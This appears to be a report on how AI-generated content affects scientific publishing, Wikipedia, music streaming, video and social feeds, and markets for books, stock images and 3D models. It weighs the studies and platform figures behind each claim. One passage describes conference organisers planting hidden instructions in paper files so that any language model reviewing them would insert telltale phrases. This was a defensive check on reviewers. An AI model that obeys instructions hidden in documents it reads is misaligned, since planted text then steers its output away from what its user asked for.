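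Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method would find a rise in output even if AI had no effect. Suppose an author's output varies randomly around a steady average, and a detector flags 30 per cent of papers at random. The chance of at least one flagged paper is 30 per cent in a month with one paper and 66 per cent in a month with three. The month of the first flagged paper, which the method treats as the month of adoption, therefore tends to be busy. The month before it, which serves as the baseline, can't contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be quiet. Under their formula, the baseline month has 30 per cent fewer papers than an average month, so an average month afterwards appears 43 per cent more productive than the baseline.

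They then tried this on real arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original method gave a rise in output of about 43 per cent. Flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data" gave about 45 per cent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 per cent. Even on data from before ChatGPT existed, the method gave about 12 per cent. AI may still have raised scientists' output, but the figures from Kusumegi and colleagues are not good evidence that it did.

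The criticism doesn't affect Kusumegi and colleagues' other main finding, about writing and merit. They scored each abstract's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

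Fluent, complex prose used to take effort to write, so it was a sign of a careful team. This result suggests that such prose now misleads reviewers, but the finding may apply mainly to careless use of AI. The researchers accept that their detector almost certainly misses people who heavily edit a model's text, so the papers it flags probably come from authors who edited less.

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from shifts in word frequency that by September 2024 AI-modified writing had reached up to 22 per cent in computer science papers, and up to 9 per cent in mathematics papers and the Nature group of journals.

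### AI reviewers and invented references

ICLR received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 conference, nearly three times as many as in 2024, partly because of the boom in AI research. The conference also needed far more reviews, and many reviewers turned to AI. Pangram, an AI-detection company, analysed about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 conference and classed 21 per cent as fully AI-generated. That figure is a better measure of how many reviews a model wrote than of how many reviewers skipped the work, because a reviewer who read the paper and had a model write up their notes could get the same label as one who never opened it.

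In 2026 the organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, checked whether reviewers who had agreed not to use language models were keeping to the agreement. They hid instructions in the papers' files for any model to include particular phrases in its review, and rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by people who had broken the agreement. The phrases were much stronger evidence than a judgement about style. But the method caught only people who pasted the whole file into a model and didn't check the result, and reviewers who know about it can avoid it.

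An invented reference is the closest equivalent in a paper to a failed software test, because anyone can search for the cited work and see whether it exists. GPTZero, which sells a tool for such checks, reported in January 2026 that it had found at least 100 invented references in about 50 papers accepted after peer review by NeurIPS, a third large conference. Those papers were about 1 per cent of the ones it scanned. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users cited slightly newer works and more books, but they counted only references they could confirm as real. They are studying invented ones separately, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

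arXiv doesn't peer-review papers, but volunteer moderators check that each one belongs there. On 31 October 2025, its computer science section announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys other people's research and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can produce either without an experiment. arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that most were little more than annotated lists of references.

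Moderators can apply this rule in a minute or so because they only have to look for proof of acceptance. But it leaves the reading to journals and conferences that are short of reviewers themselves. It also delays good surveys by unknown authors and doesn't cover ordinary research papers, though arXiv's later monthly cap on submissions does.

### Wikipedia's two rules

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes usually appear at once, so volunteers do much of their checking after publication. Deleting an article normally takes about a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that suspected AI-written articles could go through speedy deletion, which skips the discussion. One volunteer who reviews new articles had complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

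Wikipedia editors look first for traces that a careful person would have removed. Some articles contain a chatbot's reply to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Others cite works that don't exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Editors also keep a public guide to weaker signs, including too many em dashes, overuse of "moreover" and promotional words like "breathtaking". Plenty of people write that way too, so these signs justify a closer look but aren't proof.

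The March 2026 rule goes much further and forbids using a language model to write or rewrite article text, even if a person has checked every word. Contributors may still use one to copyedit their own writing or to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Volunteers no longer have to argue over whether a particular AI article is good enough, but they still have to recognise AI text, so they probably catch careless contributors far more often than careful ones.

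The English Wikipedia now uses software for some of its screening. An automatic filter has looked for possible AI text since December 2025 and for possible AI-supplied citations since September 2026. That month, the editing page also began warning people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data. The warning takes none of the volunteers' time, because the contributor sees it before anyone else has to read the text.

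Princeton University researchers estimated that AI had helped to create about 5 per cent of roughly 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024. Graphite's figures for new articles on the wider web were between 36 and 48 per cent around that time, so AI text was far less common on Wikipedia even before the new rules. The studies used different methods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The number of speedy deletions is a poor measure of what has happened since, because it rises when more volunteers go looking and excludes rejected drafts and bad paragraphs removed from longer articles. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer group that cleans up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid".

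### What a wrong refusal costs

Clarkesworld can reject stories on suspicion with little harm to the magazine because it accepts so few. Only 179 of its submissions in 2025, or 1.2 per cent, reached a second round. If Clarke wrongly rejected 100 human-written stories of average quality, the magazine would lose about one that deserved a second reading. A journal that publishes a quarter of its submissions would lose about 25 publishable papers by making the same mistake. Clarke also doesn't have to explain his rejections, whereas conferences give authors written reviews, and a scientist's career can depend on a decision. His mistakes mostly hurt the writers, who may never learn why he turned them down.

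Trusting known contributors saves more reading than any other method, but it can fail badly. The Martello Journal's contributor had an impressive record. If the accusation is true, earlier editors and prize judges were also fooled, and each acceptance made the next one easier to get.

Wikipedia can rely more on visible errors than magazines and journals can, because its articles are supposed to cite a source for anything readers might dispute. A wrong deletion also does less damage there, since someone else can rewrite the article from the same sources. But the errors are becoming less visible. In January 2026, the Wiki Education Foundation, which helps students write for Wikipedia, warned that AI text often cites sources that don't support it. A volunteer can discover in seconds that a book doesn't exist, but has to find and read a real book to learn that it doesn't support the sentence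 citing it.

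## How much AI music and video reaches an audience?

On the French music service Deezer, AI tracks make up about half of new uploads but only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and bots account for most of those plays. Video and social feeds probably show people much more AI material, though the best-known estimates come from small or unusual samples. Almost anyone can upload to these services, and no editor reviews everything before it appears. Recommendation algorithms, which predict what each user will watch or play, largely determine what people come across.

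### Half the uploads, a sliver of the listening

Deezer has run its own detector on new music since January 2025 and publishes the results every few months. The figures for all other tracks follow from the daily count and the AI share.

| Month | AI tracks a day | AI share of uploads | All other tracks a day | AI share of plays | AI plays judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | – | – |
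| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | 1–3% | up to 85% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% | about 85% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 | 1–3% | up to 85% |

Daily uploads of fully AI-generated tracks to Deezer grew ninefold, while uploads of all other music, including AI-assisted songs, stayed between 90,000 and 97,000 a day. At least among uploads, AI songs have therefore added to other music rather than replaced it.

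The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) treats June as the first month in which most uploads were AI-generated. But the notes to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) apply that figure only to peak days, so the monthly average may have been slightly under half. Deezer's October press statement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), still gave the June count of nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, so growth may have paused, or Wendel may have been repeating the old figure.

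The detector looks for traces, usually inaudible to people, that music generators leave in the audio. Deezer says it misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human-made track in 10,000, which would mean fewer than ten wrong flags a day. Deezer sells the detector to other music companies, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

Deezer applies its AI tag to whole albums to reduce mistakes, and listeners have been able to see the tags since June 2025. Anyone can still search for tagged tracks, but Deezer keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and staff playlists. In July 2026, the company said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. By the end of the year, users should be able to remove AI music from their search results.

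Wendel reports that Deezer excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer tagged 13.4 million in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the next eight months would add only 22 million, for a total of about 35 million. The 42 million may include older tracks that the company checked later.

AI music's share of plays on Deezer is harder to interpret than its share of uploads. It was about 0.5 per cent in November 2025, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, and 1 to 3 per cent two months later, according to the same outlet's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Either the share at least doubled in that time or Deezer changed how it counts plays. The reported range has not changed since, but the share could have tripled within it.

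Most plays of AI music are fraudulent. Someone uploads tracks, sets bots to play them and collects the royalties. Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of AI plays in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of plays across its whole catalogue. If 15 per cent of AI plays are genuine, people listening to AI music account for 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays. The same figures imply that AI tracks make up between about a tenth and a third of fraudulent plays, so most streaming fraud uses other music.

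### Does keeping AI out of recommendations explain the low share?

Deezer says its recommendation rule is the reason people play so little AI music. That is plausible, but AI tracks might have found few listeners anyway. Most human-made songs get few plays too, and all new uploads compete with decades of old music.

Evidence from other services is indirect. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who switched to Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran in eight countries, 74 per cent of music streaming users thought their playlists had none. In an Ipsos test a year earlier, 97 per cent of people failed to tell two AI songs from a human-made one.

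The 57 per cent figure counts anyone who arrived with at least one AI track. If everyone brought 500 songs and one song in 600 was AI-made, 57 per cent of them would have at least one. Songs wrongly flagged as AI can't explain the result, because at Deezer's stated error rate they would affect only about 5 per cent of such listeners. So AI music has reached many people's playlists on other services, but it may still be a tiny part of what each person hears.

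### Plays dilute royalties, uploads don't

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use a pro rata model to pay for music, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. They set aside a pool of money and divide it according to plays:

artist's payment = pool × (artist's plays / all plays that earn royalties)

The formula does not include the number of songs in the catalogue. Suppose the monthly pool is $1 million and one band gets 1 million of the 100 million plays of human-made music.

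| Case | Plays that earn royalties | Band's payment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI music | 100 million | $10,000 |
| AI doubles the number of uploads, but nobody plays them | 100 million | $10,000 |
| AI tracks get 2% of plays, and all of them earn royalties | 102 million | $9,800 |
| The same, but the service removes 85% of AI plays as fraud | 100.3 million | $9,970 |
| AI tracks get 10% of plays, and all of them earn royalties | 111 million | $9,000 |

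In these cases the AI plays add to the total, as bot plays do, and every musician loses the same percentage. If real listeners switch to AI songs, total plays stay the same and the loss falls on the musicians they stopped playing. A bedtime playlist of AI piano music, for example, would mainly hurt pianists.

By Deezer's figures, dilution by AI tracks currently costs musicians less than half a per cent of the royalty pool, if the company catches nearly all the fraud. On a service that caught none, AI tracks would take up to 3 per cent.

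Spotify reports that it removed 75 million tracks over 12 months. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, describes them as bulk uploads and duplicates, while Li and Banks describe them as AI-generated. The same spamming tricks work with human recordings, so the figure is a count of spam and a poor guide to the amount of AI music. Deezer probably received around 45 million tracks in all of 2025, so Spotify's total may include tracks uploaded in earlier years.

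Spotify published its main rules on AI in September 2025. It allows AI music but bars songs that imitate an artist's voice without permission. It also announced a filter that stops recommending tracks from uploaders who use spam tactics, and it supports a standard for stating in a song's credits what AI contributed.

A Spotify rule from 2024 matters as much for dilution. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year. Fraudsters often spread bot plays across many tracks so that no single one attracts attention, but 10 million plays spread evenly over 20,000 tracks is 500 each, which earns nothing. Obscure human musicians also lose their small payments under the rule.

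### Three estimates for video and social feeds

Music services can count every play, but outsiders who want to know how much AI material is in a video or social feed have to scroll through it themselves or persuade other people to share what they see.

Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* describes an October 2025 test in which the company opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It classed 104 of them, or 21 per cent, as AI-generated. It also classed 165, or 33 per cent, as "brainrot", meaning compulsive and nonsensical videos, often made with AI. None of the first 16 videos fell into either category.

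The 21 per cent comes from 500 videos shown to one account on one occasion, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about four points, doesn't apply. The feed changes with what its user watches, so one strange video can lead to more, and someone with years of viewing history would see a different feed. Kapwing accepts that it can't tell whether YouTube's algorithm favours AI videos or just reflects what people upload. The company sells video-editing software, and The Decoder credits the report's graphics to both Kapwing and NeoMam Studios, a content-marketing agency, so the study also serves as publicity.

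For *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, New York Times reporters spent several weeks watching popular children's channels such as CoComelon in a private browser, then scrolling through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos, including one in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg.

In one 15-minute session that followed a CoComelon video, the investigation found that more than 40 per cent of the videos appeared to have AI visuals, judging by YouTube's labels, visible errors and an AI detector. People often quote this as finding that 40 per cent of all videos recommended to children are AI-made, but the article gives no rate for the full 1,000, and a newspaper has a reason to lead with its most striking session. The investigation is good evidence that a toddler's feed can fill up with AI videos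 quickly, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The largest scan covers text. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, analysed 43 million posts that users of GPTZero's browser extension scrolled past between February and October 2026. The extension labels each post as human, mixed or AI. From July to October, it flagged these shares as AI:

| Site | Posts flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 42% |
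| Facebook | 25% |
| X | 13% |
| Reddit | about 5% |
| YouTube | about 5% |
| All five | 18% |

The YouTube figure does not contradict Kapwing's, because the extension checks text, not the videos. Text length may explain some of the differences between sites. Detectors work poorly on very short texts, and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of posts of 1,000 to 2,000 characters.

Only people who install the extension and log in contribute data, and they are likely to care about AI more than most. The software engineer in Bloomberg's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026), for example, uses the extension to decide which posts to skip. Users' feeds may contain more or less AI content than other people's. The LinkedIn share rose from about 30 per cent in March to 42 per cent in July, but the extension's users may also have changed over those months. The scan counts each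 distinct post once, however many people saw it, so it measures what is in the feeds and is only a rough measure of exposure.

GPTZero sells AI detection, and its product page promotes its extension with a countdown to the day the internet becomes entirely AI-made. Its rival Pangram has the same commercial interest. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026) used data from people who had agreed to share their scans, and found that Pangram's extension flagged a quarter of long posts. On LinkedIn, it flagged more than 40 per cent as completely AI-generated. 404 Media, which reported on the scan, disclosed that Pangram used to advertise with it. Both detectors flagged the most AI text on LinkedIn, which is fairly good evidence for the ranking. The exact percentages could still be wrong for ordinary users, because both companies studied people who chose to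 install an AI detector.

### Why platforms pay for slop and fight it

Platforms pay for slop through the same programmes that pay other creators. TikTok's rewards programme is open to creators with 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to Li and Banks. Paying for reach favours people who can make videos in bulk. If one video in 200 becomes a hit, a person who makes one a week would wait almost four years for a hit on average, while someone who uses AI to make 50 a week would wait about a month. A speaker at a discussion held by the think tank Brookings (2026) described YouTubers who teach this method for children's videos, telling people to produce them at scale because something will eventually trend.

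Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, earned $4.25 million a year from 2.07 billion views, and The Decoder reports an estimate of $33.6 million a year for the top ten slop channels together. These estimates multiply views by an average rate, about $2 per thousand views for the monkey channel, and assume that the channels receive advertising money. Short videos usually pay far less per view than long ones, so real incomes are probably much lower. But a modest income can be enough. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who says most slop producers live in middle-income countries, such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where typical wages are below what YouTube might pay. A former Montessori teacher in Pakistan told The New York Times that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job.

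The platforms also supply AI video tools. Google put its video generator Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and Meta has an AI video feed called Vibes. Li and Banks quote a Facebook executive who said the site treats slop like human-made content and lets the algorithm respond to what users like. This leaves the sorting to users, although fake accounts can also like videos.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, has compared generative AI to the synthesizer's arrival in music, but he also made managing AI slop a priority for 2026. One reason to manage it is that advertisers don't want their brands next to junk. Suppose slop brings in 20 per cent of a site's views, and viewers would spend three-quarters of that time on the site's other videos if slop were removed. The site would lose 5 per cent of its views, and it would come out ahead only if advertisers paid at least 5.3 per cent more for each remaining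 view. If most of those viewers would leave the site, a company that cares only about this year's revenue has little reason to remove slop.

### What the platforms changed, and whether exposure fell

Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, listed the measures social platforms had announced by August. Several reduce the reward for posting AI content. YouTube limits payments for AI-made copies of other creators' videos, and X does the same for AI deepfakes. Snapchat has gone as far as Deezer by no longer recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed.

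YouTube's enforcement has often followed outside pressure. When The New York Times sent it five example channels, YouTube cut all five off from advertising money and from YouTube Kids, its app for children. This suggests that YouTube's own checks were missing channels that a reporter could find by scrolling. In March 2026 it shut down seven more channels in response to the story *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Sullivan, 2026). YouTube also requires creators to label AI videos only if they look realistic, which exempts the cartoons that toddlers mostly watch.

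Other measures give users more control. Pinterest lets people reduce AI material in their feeds, and TikTok was testing something similar early in 2026. YouTube added a way for parents to limit time on Shorts, which reduces all viewing, good and bad. These settings help only people who find them and turn them on. In the Ipsos survey, 41 per cent of music streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated songs, so a filter that is off by default will probably miss many people who want one.

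LinkedIn has published the clearest sign that exposure fell. In July it added a button for marking posts as AI slop, and more than a million people clicked it in the first two weeks. In August its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said members' views of what LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen 40 per cent in a few weeks, Rogelberg reports. The company is also replacing its "enhance your post" tool, which used AI to rewrite people's posts, with one that only proofreads.

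GPTZero's scan found no such drop. It flagged 42 per cent of LinkedIn posts in July and 42 per cent from July to October as a whole. Both results could be right, because LinkedIn counts views of posts it considers slop, while GPTZero counts AI posts of any quality, regardless of views. LinkedIn could have pushed the worst posts far down the feed while people kept writing as many posts with AI. But LinkedIn chose the definition of slop and the starting date. A 40 per cent fall could be from 10 per cent of all views to 6, or from 1 per cent to 0.6.

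Deezer's figures cover a longer period, from January to June 2026, when daily AI uploads rose by half while their share of plays stayed within the same range. If the share was constant, each day's uploads received about a third fewer plays per track than before, relative to all listening. The recommendation rule was in force throughout, so this would mean that the filter kept AI music's share of plays from growing with uploads but did not reduce it.

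## What happens to sales and prices where books and images are sold?

Buyers have paid for AI work in every market covered here, but much more readily in some than in others. On one large stock-image website, AI images sold nearly as readily as other images. AI-written novels made up a fifth of titles in a sample of self-published fiction and an eighth of sales. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, AI-generated models made up about one in six uploads and one in 40 purchases. Sellers who don't use AI lost sales in the image market and probably lost income in most kinds of popular fiction.

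### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books on Amazon. About 100,000 appeared each month between 2020 and mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram's detector. The share with AI text was close to zero before 2023, then rose to 30 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and more than 60 per cent in 2025. That fits the release figures, because if people had kept publishing 100,000 human-written books a month, two-thirds of the 300,000 monthly releases would be AI books.

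Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, so a badly written bestseller counts as good. Their main measure is the number of reader ratings. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, they counted each book's ratings in February and April 2026 and used the growth to project its total six years after release. Ratings are a reasonable but imprecise guide to sales. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a correlation of about 0.6 between the two, measured seven months after release.

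AI books received about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their sales ranks were worse, and their average star rating was 4.22, compared with 4.46 for human-written books. The gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025, while human-written books received about as many ratings as before.

In eight smaller categories, AI books from 2023 drew 89 per cent fewer ratings than other books, but only 35 per cent fewer than other books by the same author. Much of the gap comes from who uses AI, since newcomers and authors whose earlier books had done poorly were the most likely to adopt it. Even the 35 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect of AI, because authors may use it mostly for books they care less about.

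The 200 most popular new books in each category and month did no better than before, but lower-ranked books did better. In a category where releases doubled, the 700th most popular book drew roughly 2.3 times as many ratings as it otherwise would have.

### Why the average can fall while readers gain

This table uses invented figures for one month's new books.

| | Human-written | AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|
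| Excellent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Decent | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Poor | 80 | 190 | 270 |
| Share at least decent | 20% | 5% | 10% |

If AI raises the number of books worth reading from 20 to 30 but halves their share of all books, readers who can easily find the good ones have more to choose from, but those who pick at random are half as likely to get one.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate readers' benefit with a standard model of consumer choice:

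benefit ∝ ln(1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ))

Here δ is a book's appeal, which the researchers work out from its ratings, and Σ adds up all the year's new books. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely books replace one another. When it is high, a new book mostly takes readers from other books and adds little benefit. Adding AI books to the human-written ones raised the benefit by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. Other plausible values of σ put the 2025 gain between 3.2 and 9.8 per cent.

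Every extra book adds something to the sum, however bad the book is, so the formula can't produce a loss in this comparison, and the data determine only the size of the gain. The model also leaves out the time people spend finding a good book. The gain is a percentage of the value of one year's new books, so it is smaller as a share of all reading.

The estimate has also changed a lot between versions. In January 2026, the researchers expected a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. A later version, summarised in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), compared the whole market before and after language models. It estimated that readers would have lost 13 per cent if the number of books had stayed the same as average quality fell. Because the number of books rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, readers instead gained about 5 per cent.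 The abstract of the newest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain as modest and gives no figure.

The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reaches a similar view, provided people can easily ignore the bad books. Star ratings and sales ranks help them do that, but a new book by an unknown author has neither and now competes for its first readers with three times as many other new books.

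### Less money per novel

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI-generated books affect other books in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They randomly chose 14,419 genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published. They ran the full text of each novel through an AI detector and matched each novel to its daily sales on Amazon.

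| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than 25 per cent AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. Most sold little, but the most successful sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

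The paper's most dramatic figures are its least reliable. The number of sampled books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold in three years, while revenue grew only ninefold. But the sample includes only books published since January 2023, so it started almost empty. Even at a constant rate of release, it would have been 13 times as large after 13 quarters as after the first. Older books also tend to sell less, so revenue per book would have fallen as the sample aged, even without AI.

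A fairer comparison covers each book's sales up to 90 days after release, including advance orders. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text it fell in seven, so weak AI titles lowering the average can't explain the fall. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where books without AI text earned 35 per cent more. AI reached this group latest and least, so dilution would produce this pattern. However, eight genres are a small sample, and a fashion for fantasy would produce the same pattern.

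The finding is hard to reconcile with the steady popularity of human-written books in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, but they count ratings in every category, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measure revenue in one crowded part of the market. Revenue can fall even if readership doesn't, because authors may cut their prices.

Dilution also seems stronger where readers pay by subscription. Kindle Unlimited lets Amazon customers borrow books for a monthly fee. In genres with more titles on the service, the sales lead of books without AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller than in other genres.

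Lower earnings haven't yet driven established authors away. Those active before ChatGPT have released more books since 2024, and Reimers and Waldfogel report in the newest version of their paper that these authors' output of non-AI books was stable.

### Amazon's limits

Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new books a day since September 2023. An article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives a stricter limit of ten a week. The article is about a man who has 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale and tries to add ten every week.

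A limit of ten books a week allows 520 a year, far more than almost anyone publishes. In the January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, each year's tenth most prolific author in the eight smaller categories released about 20 books a year before 2023 and more than 100 in 2025, about a fifth of the limit. The limit also couldn't have prevented the increase in new books, because fewer than 5,000 accounts publishing ten a week could supply the 200,000 extra books a month.

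Limiting uploads also does little about books that nobody reads. One author in the study had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total. These books do readers little harm if they rank low in search results, so search ranking probably matters more than the upload limit.

### A stock-image website that let AI in

Stock-image websites sell photographs and illustrations to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022, a very large one announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Sellers had to label these images, and the site banned AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam (2025) used this ban as a comparison in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They tracked 1,841 search terms, treating each as a small market, and measured how ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" changed relative to the 395 brand names. Anything that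 affected the whole site, such as a fall in advertising budgets, should have affected both groups.

Goldberg presented newer estimates in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The 2025 column below gives the paper's logarithmic estimates as percentages.

| Monthly change compared with the brand markets | 2025 paper | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
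| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists not using AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78 per cent for images and 39 per cent for sales, apparently because it reports the logarithmic estimates as percentages. Both sets of estimates show that buyers bought more images overall but fewer made without AI.

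Buyers pay the same for any image, through a subscription that covers a set number, and the artist gets a third of the price. Extra supply therefore couldn't lower prices, but each new image became less likely to sell, which affects artists much like a price cut.

In the six months between the announcement and the arrival of AI images, the number of active artists fell by about 14 per cent relative to the brand markets. Buyers' choices don't account for the whole fall, because some artists left before they faced any competition, perhaps because they expected to lose sales or objected to the policy.

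The comparison would also exaggerate the losses if artists moved from ordinary subjects to branded ones, because that would raise activity in the comparison group. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis, giving more weight to the brand markets whose images looked least like the ordinary ones, and got similar results.

The researchers estimated quality with a model trained on sales from before the policy to predict which images would sell. In the 2026 estimates, predicted quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among images made without AI, which suggests that the weaker artists left. The 2025 paper found that variety rose by 28 to 35 per cent, but by 2026 the researchers reported that AI images clustered around similar content, while other artists moved into niches.

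Illustrators on Pixiv, an art-sharing website, reacted similarly. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that those who drew characters from franchises popular with AI users, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Illustrators more exposed to AI also avoided the tags used on AI images and drew from a wider range of franchises.

### 3D models

CGTrader sells more than two million 3D models to architects, game designers and people with 3D printers, according to Fortune (2026). CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that AI-generated models made up 17.6 per cent of uploads, 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue from June 2025 to May 2026. In *The Economy Has Spoken*, Tangermann (2026) concluded that AI-generated goods have almost no economic value.

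That goes too far, because it compares AI models' share of new content with their share of purchases from the whole catalogue, which people mostly made before AI models were common. CGTrader reports that listings rose by 18.5 per cent. If that is the growth of the whole catalogue, the year's new models made up about 16 per cent of it, and the year's AI models less than 3 per cent. AI models from earlier years would raise that figure somewhat. Buyers may therefore have chosen AI models nearly as often as their share of the catalogue would predict, or perhaps half as often, but probably not one-seventh as often, as the headline figures would imply.

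AI models made up 2.6 per cent of purchases but brought in 1.1 per cent of revenue, so on average they sold for about 42 per cent of the price of other models. Their share of purchases rose from about 1 to 3.5 per cent during the year, and CGTrader attributes the rise partly to low prices.

CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (July 2026) relayed complaints from artists on CGTrader and its rival TurboSquid. The complaints are compatible with CGTrader's own figures, which show 5.1 per cent more models sold but a 9.7 per cent fall in the average price. If that is the price buyers paid, total revenue fell by about 5 per cent and, with 18.5 per cent more listings, average revenue per listing fell by about 20 per cent.

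Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models, while models rated 7 to 9 out of 10 kept about two-thirds of the revenue from models for computer graphics. CGTrader says the pressure was worst in categories that are easy to flood, such as furniture and food. A spokeswoman told 404 Media that the growth in uploads could make human artists harder to find.

### Why did AI work sell in one market and not another?

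Setting AI's share of sales against its share of supply gives a rough measure of how willingly buyers accept it.

| Market | AI share of supply | AI share of sales | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | about 64% of new images | about 60% | 0.9 |
| Self-published genre novels | 20% of titles | 12% | 0.6 |
| 3D models | 17.6% of uploads | 2.6% | 0.15 |

The image figures are approximate and derived from the 2026 estimates. Goldberg and Lam's 2025 paper also gives a simple average in which AI made up 36 per cent of new images, which would put the ratio above one. Using AI's share of the whole catalogue would raise the 3D ratio.

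Part of the difference is probably how much a buyer can see before paying. Buyers can see the whole of a stock image, so a journalist who needs a picture of a petrol station can tell in seconds whether it will do. A novel's preview covers only the opening pages. A 3D model can look perfect in its preview and still have a faulty structure. Such faults are a particular problem for printing, because a model with gaps in its surface fails on the printer. About 4 per cent of the print buyers CGTrader surveyed said AI models worked well. Among its computer-graphics buyers, 5 per cent said AI worked well, 20 per cent had tried it and found it not good enough, and 7 per cent used it only after heavy editing.

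The sites also filter differently. People at the stock-image website check every submission for technical quality and originality, so the worst AI images never reach buyers. Amazon's self-publishing service does little comparable screening, which leaves readers to sort the good books from the bad.

Price doesn't explain the pattern. AI-generated 3D models sold relatively poorly even though they were far cheaper than other 3D models, while AI-generated images sold well at the same price as photographs.

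Labels don't explain the difference between the two markets either. Buyers on the stock-image site could see which images AI had made and filter them out, yet they bought them in large numbers. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but doesn't pass this on to customers, and none of the 14,419 novels had a notice saying whether it contained any. Readers still bought fewer of the AI books, so they were mostly reacting to the books themselves, or to reviews and online lists in which other readers warned of AI slop.

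### Would labels or human-made certificates help buyers?

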